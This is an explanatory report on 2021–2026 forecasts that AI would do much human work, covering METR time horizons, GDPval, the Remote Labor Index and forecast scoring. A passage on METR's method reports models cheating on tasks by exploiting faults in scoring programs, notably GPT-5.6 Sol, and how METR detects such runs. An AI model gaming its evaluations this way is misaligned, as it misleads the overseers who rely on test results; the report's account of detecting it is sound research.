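# AI and human work by 2026: what was forecast, what systems can do, and what changed

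## What it means for AI to do a large share of human work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write text and computer code and analyse documents. When people set them up as agents, they also use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, without anyone directing each step. From 2021 on, many forecasters, researchers and company leaders predicted that such systems would be able to do a large share of human work by about 2026. Now that 2026 is ending, were those predictions correct?

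The claim that AI does a large share of human work can refer to capability, adoption or labour effects, and a forecast can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is the use of AI in actual work. A labour effect is a change in employment, hiring, hours or wages that AI causes.

A 2023 forecast that AI would be doing most of a programmer's work by 2026 would look rather good on capability, weaker on adoption, and worse still on labour effects. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems complete tasks in AI research and development that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed tasks of a few seconds. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Anthropic,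 the company that makes the Claude models, found that a language model could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but it observed people using Claude at work for only 33%. It also found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, and only tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25.

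The 33% leaves out use of rival products and gives half weight to uses in which Claude helps a person instead of replacing a step. The 94% comes from 2023 judgements about whether a model could make a task at least twice as fast, which is a lower bar than doing the task alone. The gap between them is still real, and it extends beyond computer work. In health care, for example, the 2023 raters marked authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully feasible, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it. Legal limits, awkward software and the need for a human check can all prevent AI from being used for a feasible task.

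An AI system may be able to do a task but not more cheaply than a person. For example, it might write a sound contract but need so much computing and checking that a junior lawyer would cost less. Evidence that AI can do a task is therefore not yet evidence that it can do the task more cheaply than a person, or that it is actually doing that work.

### Tasks, occupations and physical work

Economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database splits 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. A new tool speeds up or replaces particular tasks, and it is difficult to estimate from those changes how whole jobs will be affected.

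By a widely used method, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that a language model could do them or speed them up. These include writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the exposed tasks fill only 16% of therapists' working time, with most of the rest spent on massage. The estimates are based on workers' reports of how often they do each task and a language model's ranking of which tasks take longer. Across the economy, weighting tasks by estimated time changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed.

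It also matters whether AI takes over all of a job's tasks or only some. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which took over the operator's work and sharply cut demand for operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The expense tool frees time for other tasks, so demand for economists may fall only a little, or even rise. History has more cases of the second kind. According to the workplace publication Charter, the economist James Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. This history is only partly reassuring, because earlier machines each took over a fairly narrow range of tasks, while the forecasts discussed here concern a technology that might take over most tasks.

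Most tests of AI at work leave out physical work and cover only what a person does at a computer. GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI built, draws on occupations in which at least 60% of tasks are digital, and it excludes manual labour. Anthropic found too little use of Claude to register in jobs held by 30% of US workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and dishwashers. If a forecaster meant all human work, the forecast would be false even if AI could master every desk task in the economy. Many forecasters meant only cognitive work, though some did not say so.

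### HLMI and FAOL

Surveys of AI researchers have tried to define the end point in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people can.

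Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so FAOL, despite its name, could be reached while every worker still had a job.

Survey respondents have always put FAOL much later than HLMI, although *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the survey that introduced both, called the two questions "logically similar". In the 2023 survey, respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, about 70 years later.

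HLMI is about tasks, while FAOL is about whole occupations. Whether HLMI would bring FAOL depends on what an occupation is. If a nurse's job is a list of tasks, machines that can do everything on the list can do the job. But a nurse also decides which task comes next, carries information from one patient to another through a long shift, and notices things that aren't on any list. A machine might pass a test on each listed task and still be unable to work the shift. One can reply that working the shift is also a task, so "every task" already includes it. Grace and colleagues lean toward this view and think HLMI either implies FAOL or means it is close.

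AI Impacts does not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or thought about adoption despite being told not to. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the two questions went to different people, with 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, so individual respondents did not contradict themselves.

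Small changes in wording can make a definition much easier or harder to meet. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 Americans in 2018, used the same term for machines that do "almost all" economically relevant tasks better than the median human. A machine could meet that definition while failing at some tasks, performing worse than every expert and costing more than a person. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of such machines by 2026. Machines have not met the literal definition, because economically relevant tasks include cooking and farm work. If "tasks" means only desk tasks, it is much less clear whether they have met it.

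### What delegating a task saves

Even where AI can do a task, the time it saves depends on how often it succeeds and how long a person needs to check. Say a task takes a person *t* minutes. The person hands it to an AI system, spends *r* minutes reviewing the result, and does the task from scratch if the result is bad. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches every failure, the average cost in human time is

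*r* + (1 − *p*)*t* minutes.

If a task takes a person an hour and reviewing the AI's attempt takes ten minutes, a system that succeeds half the time reduces the person's average time to 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes. At a 90% success rate, the average is 16 minutes. Delegation saves time only when the success rate *p* is greater than *r*/*t*, the review time divided by the task time, which here is one in six.

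Now take a job made of ten such tasks, 600 minutes in all, of which AI can attempt six.

| Success rate on the six tasks | Minutes per delegated task | Minutes for the whole job | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 480 | 20% |
| 90% | 16 | 336 | 44% |
| 100% | 10 | 300 | 50% |

In the first row, a reporter could accurately say either that AI can attempt 60% of the job or that it saves 20% of the time. The occupation isn't automated in any row, since the person still has to do four of the tasks and review the other six.

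Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied this formula to real professional tasks and added the model's running time. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's work took 109. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, worked about 90 times faster than the experts. Graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time, and including review and redoing reduced the speedup to 1.12 times. Using the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, would have slowed the experts down. The calculation is unfavorable to the models because it assumes that an expert completely redoes every losing piece of work, although graders most often called GPT-5's losing work acceptable but weaker. Review time would still limit the gains from better models. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that on these figures the speedup could not pass 3.6 times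 even if GPT-5 never failed, as long as a person still spent 109 minutes checking.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer in the one-hour example misses one failure in ten, the average time at 50% success falls from 40 minutes to 37, because the missed failures are not redone, and five tasks in every hundred go out wrong. Delegation now saves an average of 23 minutes a task compared with doing everything by hand. If a person working alone would make no mistakes, that saving is worthwhile only when each missed error takes less than 460 minutes to put right. A typo meets that condition, but a wrong dose does not.

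Lijo tested a version of this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure what happens in offices. It still gives a reason to distrust any time saving reported without an error count.

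### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast starts with a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what will count as the event, who will measure it and when. These details can change how accurate a forecast looks. For example, a survey on AI progress in 2025 included OSWorld, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of simple computer use. The median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI, a research group, first gave the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from about 6 points to nearly 13.

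A careful forecaster gives a spread of probabilities rather than one date, and people quote different points from it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the most likely date. An 80% interval runs from the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which it has a 90% chance. Someone who gives an event a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029. If the event doesn't happen in 2027, critics may call this person wrong, even though the forecast gave a 75% chance that it wouldn't happen that year.

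The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. ForecastBench, the ongoing test of language models behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, at first ranked forecasters by Brier score.

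A scenario that covers several years needs a different measure, such as the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, divides the actual pace of progress by the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, the project's detailed scenario from April 2025. A ratio of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall ratio was about 0.65. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories would have raised it to 0.75, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The score of the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, also depends on the method, in this case on how near misses are counted. Of its 69 graded forecasts, 33 were hits and 13 were partly right, for a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partly right forecasts.

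Vague forecasts cannot be scored, because nobody can say which outcome would have counted against them. Even *AI 2027*, which is unusually specific, said that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader of the grading had taken this to mean retraining every day or week, while the graders accepted a few successive versions of what was probably the same underlying model. "AI will do a large share of human work by 2026" is much vaguer. It leaves open whether the share is of tasks, hours or wages, how much is large, whether physical work counts, and whether "do" means can do or does. The statements by company leaders that named 2026 have to be checked on each of these points. Someone could score, for example, a forecast that by 31 December 2026 an AI system will produce work that experts, not knowing who made it, rate at least as good as a professional's on half of a named set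 of tasks.

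## Measuring the length of task that AI can complete

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a system gets right, but it is hard to know what that means for work. A system that solves 70% of one set of programming problems may be better or worse than one that solves 40% of a harder set. Benchmarks also reach saturation, when the best systems all score too high to be told apart. In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed putting easy and hard tasks on a single scale based on how long each takes a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success.

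The hours measure how difficult a task is, though people often misread them as how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a two-hour task.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four file names. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular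 simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data files, after working out the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

METR timed professionals as they did these tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human times.

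Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and METR turned every result into a pass or a fail. Success rates fell fairly steadily as tasks got longer, as long as one counts length in doublings: going from one hour to two costs a system about as much as going from eight hours to sixteen. Kwa and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

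Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(−*b*). The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks in a large family of similar ones each get less weight, so that one kind of puzzle can't dominate the result.

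The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* × 2^(−1.386/*b*)

In February 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The longer figure is 13.8 times the shorter one, or 3.79 doublings, so *b* is 1.386/3.79, about 0.37 (or about 0.53 in METR's formula, which uses natural logarithms). This shallow curve implies a 97% chance of success on a one-minute task, 66% on a four-hour task (half a day's work) and, if it holds beyond the longest tasks in the suite, 37% on a 40-hour task (a week's work).

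Which horizon matters depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work. Delegating a task at the 50% horizon saves time only if review takes less than half as long as doing the task, and at the 80% horizon only if it takes less than four-fifths as long.

An AI with a 50% success rate can also succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. According to METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes could delegate those with very little checking.

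METR has since replaced the 14.5-hour estimate. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow by penalising steep ones. The mistake had raised the 50% horizon for strong models. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 on version 1.1 of the task suite is 11 hours 59 minutes, which METR (2026) used later that month in an analysis of its own method.

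### From two seconds to more than sixteen hours

METR released version 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks. In the table, only the figure for GPT-2 comes from the original suite.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
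| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and predate the March correction, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. By March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The interval for Opus 4.6 also comes from that essay.

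Some of the improvement is visible in transcripts of failed runs. Kwa and colleagues read 31 by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, which happened in 16 of its failures and 8 of GPT-4's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

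To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The 2025 paper put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In early 2026 the usual figure was about four months, and in November it was about 3.6. This looks like a steady acceleration, but the three figures don't all measure the same thing. METR's January results make it possible to separate the effect of the start date from the effect of changing the tasks:

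| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The four-month figure is the doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. A fit to all the models since 2019 still gave more than six months at that time, because it included the slower early years. The new task suite also made the trend steeper, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

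Still, models have clearly improved faster than the original trend. With a doubling every seven months, the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 would have grown to about 3 hours 20 minutes a year later. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and the lower bound of its confidence interval is above 5 hours. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 10.

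One objection is that not all doublings are equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at the bottom of this flat stretch, so some of the apparent progress in 2023 and 2024 was probably easier than it looked. Progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was harder, because that model's horizon was already an hour, where difficulty rises with length again. The twelvefold increase over the following year equals a doubling every 3.3 months.

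### Why the newest figures are so uncertain

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimating a 50% horizon requires many tasks both shorter and longer than it, some that the system passes and some that it fails, and METR has few tasks that are long enough. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, its page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the table gives only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

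The task lengths are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors matter most for the longest tasks. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated, so many are probably shorter than their labels. METR found that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. As a cruder check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't explain why those horizons are so long.

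The choice of curve can distort the estimates. Strong models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. This effect may partly explain why the gap between the two horizons in the first estimate for Opus 4.6 was much larger than the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues had found. METR's alternative curves also often raise the 80% horizon, so that figure, which matters to readers who care about reliable work, may be too low.

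A handful of tasks can also change the result a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a company might have trained its model on them. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from excluding the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate, partly because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem in general.

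METR concludes that most reasonable changes to the method would lower recent 50% horizons but leave them inside the published intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics.

A newer difficulty is cheating, in which a model may pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its estimated horizon ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating runs. That range covers more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent rate. One could argue for counting cheating runs as failures, since an employer would have to throw such work away, but this understates what a model can do if it could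 have completed the task honestly.

These problems mostly do not undermine the trend. If METR has judged every task to be twice as long as it really is, every model's horizon is double what it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them up or down by a factor of 2.3.

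The same reanalysis found that METR's treatment of human failures may make the horizons too low. METR uses only the times from successful human attempts, but on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The failures also show that the 50% standard is close to the success rate of the skilled people who attempted these tasks.

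Errors that differ between short and long tasks matter more, because they can change the slope of the trend. If METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth at the top would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators had estimated the human times, and found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days. For models from the same period, the doubling time on METR's own tasks was 143 days. The difference probably comes from an error of this kind, in which the annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take. That would have made the weaker models look worse than they were and the improvement look faster.

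### What an hour of work stands for

Even a perfectly measured horizon would be based on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the project. The people METR timed had about as much context as a freelancer or a new hire. Most employees know their project, their colleagues and the reasons for earlier decisions, so they can work much faster. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour task on METR's scale would take the person who normally does that work between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

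METR itself makes this point in reply to people who think an eight-hour horizon means that AI can do anyone's full day of work. It adds that the tasks come from a few technical fields. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A system with a 12-hour horizon in programming could have a horizon of a few minutes in another field.

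The hours must also belong to one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Quite a lot of office work that fills a week is a series of short, separate tasks, so an AI with a modest time horizon could do more of it than the total hours suggest.

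Many critics would like a horizon at 99% reliability, since few employers would accept a system that fails half the time. METR replies that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate (the 2025 paper had them doubling every 207 and 204 days), so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how long a task AI can do with 99% reliability today. Some people expect the growth curve to level off. METR answers that the data show no sign of this yet, and that fitting such a curve to only its early part would put the ceiling almost anywhere.

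The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs have neither. Kwa and colleagues tried to test whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is decent evidence that messiness delays progress without stopping it. However, even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, so the test could not show what happens on work that only a person can judge. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when a person judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

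### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements aimed at both weaknesses, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It extended the suite with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

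A working week is roughly what the earlier results implied. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 hours takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at 3.6 months per doubling. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the trend would reach 40 hours around August. The agreement is some evidence that the growth up to early 2026 was not a product of the old suite's last few tasks. It is weaker evidence about the exact length, because the lengths of the added tasks are also estimates, and it is hard to estimate how long a stranger would need for a job that takes a week or more.

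The results on open-ended tasks were less impressive. METR picked some tasks that require judgment and bear on whether AI could automate AI research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines within one company. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

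Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true only if the newest designs were good enough to be debatable but not good enough to use. That would still be a large improvement in one year on work that nobody can score automatically.

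Judgment is likely to lag because much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can with code and mathematics. It is much harder to use for decisions such as which research question to pursue, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI capability and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

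OpenAI has seen the same gap internally, where its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.6 should succeed at about 80% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because it borrows the slope from another company's model, and because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects far better than METR's contractors know theirs, so a three-hour task for a researcher might take a contractor days. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing context and part from the lack of a clear check, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

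People disagree about what to conclude. Some think judgment is improving along the same exponential path but lags behind, as the messier tasks did in 2025. The change in evaluation design over the past year and the doubling of OpenAI's success rate since March both support this view. Others think the gap between the time horizon and performance on other work will keep widening, because companies train their models on the kind of task that METR can measure. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued for more realistic tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's move towards them. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. An expert has to read every attempt at a task that has no automatic score, and two experts may well disagree about whether an evaluation is worth running.

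## Tests on samples of professional work

Few people are paid to do tasks that a computer can score automatically, so a time horizon is only indirect evidence about ordinary jobs. Several groups have tested AI systems more directly, by giving them the kind of work that professionals are paid for and judging the results by professional standards. The two best-known tests came out about a month apart in autumn 2025, and their results seemed to contradict each other. The best model did nearly as well as experienced professionals on OpenAI's GDPval, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

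### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, and the AI must return a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Another professional from the same occupation compares the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and either picks the better one or calls a tie.

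Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure slightly overstates the model's performance because it counts every tie in the model's favour. Scores had been rising roughly linearly. Models also did better when they reasoned for longer or were given more context, so they would presumably do worse with the vague requests that people often send their colleagues.

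The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, collected 240 of these projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The agents work from the freelancer's original brief, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent, Manus, met this standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 met it on four. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete.

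GDPval's graders rated GPT-5's work as good as the expert's or better 39% of the time, but the model scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Different grading methods could explain part of the gap. GDPval's graders choose which work they prefer, so a report with a minor error can still beat a duller one without errors. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work, and a client can't use a building plan with a missing floor, even if the rest is drawn well.

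But grading can't explain most of the gap. Much of the GPT-5 work that lost on GDPval was still acceptable, so grading only for acceptability would have raised its score above 39% and widened the gap.

The projects themselves probably matter more. A GDPval task is one self-contained piece of work, which took the experts just under seven hours on average. The freelance projects took about 29 hours on average, and many have several parts that have to fit together. If an agent gets each of five parts right half the time, and its success on one part doesn't affect the others, it will get the whole project right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A system can therefore be close to an expert on single pieces of work and still almost never complete a project correctly. The freelance projects also include a lot of animation, audio and three-dimensional design, where an agent has to look at or listen to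 its own work to notice mistakes.

GDPval is the better guide to how AI performs when a person divides up a job and hands over well-specified pieces, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to what happens when a client sends the brief to an AI agent with nobody else involved. Neither score measures the share of human work that AI could do in 2025.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached parity with the experts on GDPval, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still. OpenAI now runs a second version internally. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks OpenAI used in its November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. Results on this internal test are weaker evidence than results on the original, for which OpenAI published 220 tasks and an automated grading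 service.

People still quoted the 2.5% figure from the Remote Labor Index in November 2026, when it was more than a year old. By then the best models had a time horizon about ten times as long as GPT-5's, so the figure is a poor guide to how well current agents would do on the same projects. Newer tests with similarly strict grading are better guides.

### Stricter tests in 2026

Agents' Last Exam has pass rates well below GDPval's. The University of California, Berkeley, and the RDI Foundation lead the project, and more than 300 specialists contributed. Its tasks are long pieces of professional work whose outcomes can be verified. Version 1.1 has 122 reference tasks from 55 non-physical branches of industry, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund the project. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the first results, from mid-2026,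 with 24.0%, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 22.0%. Many models passed none of the hardest tasks.

The leading models have changed since then. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous best model, and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's score excludes nine of the 122 tasks, about 7%, on which a fallback model was used. Including them could noticeably change the 5.5-point gap.

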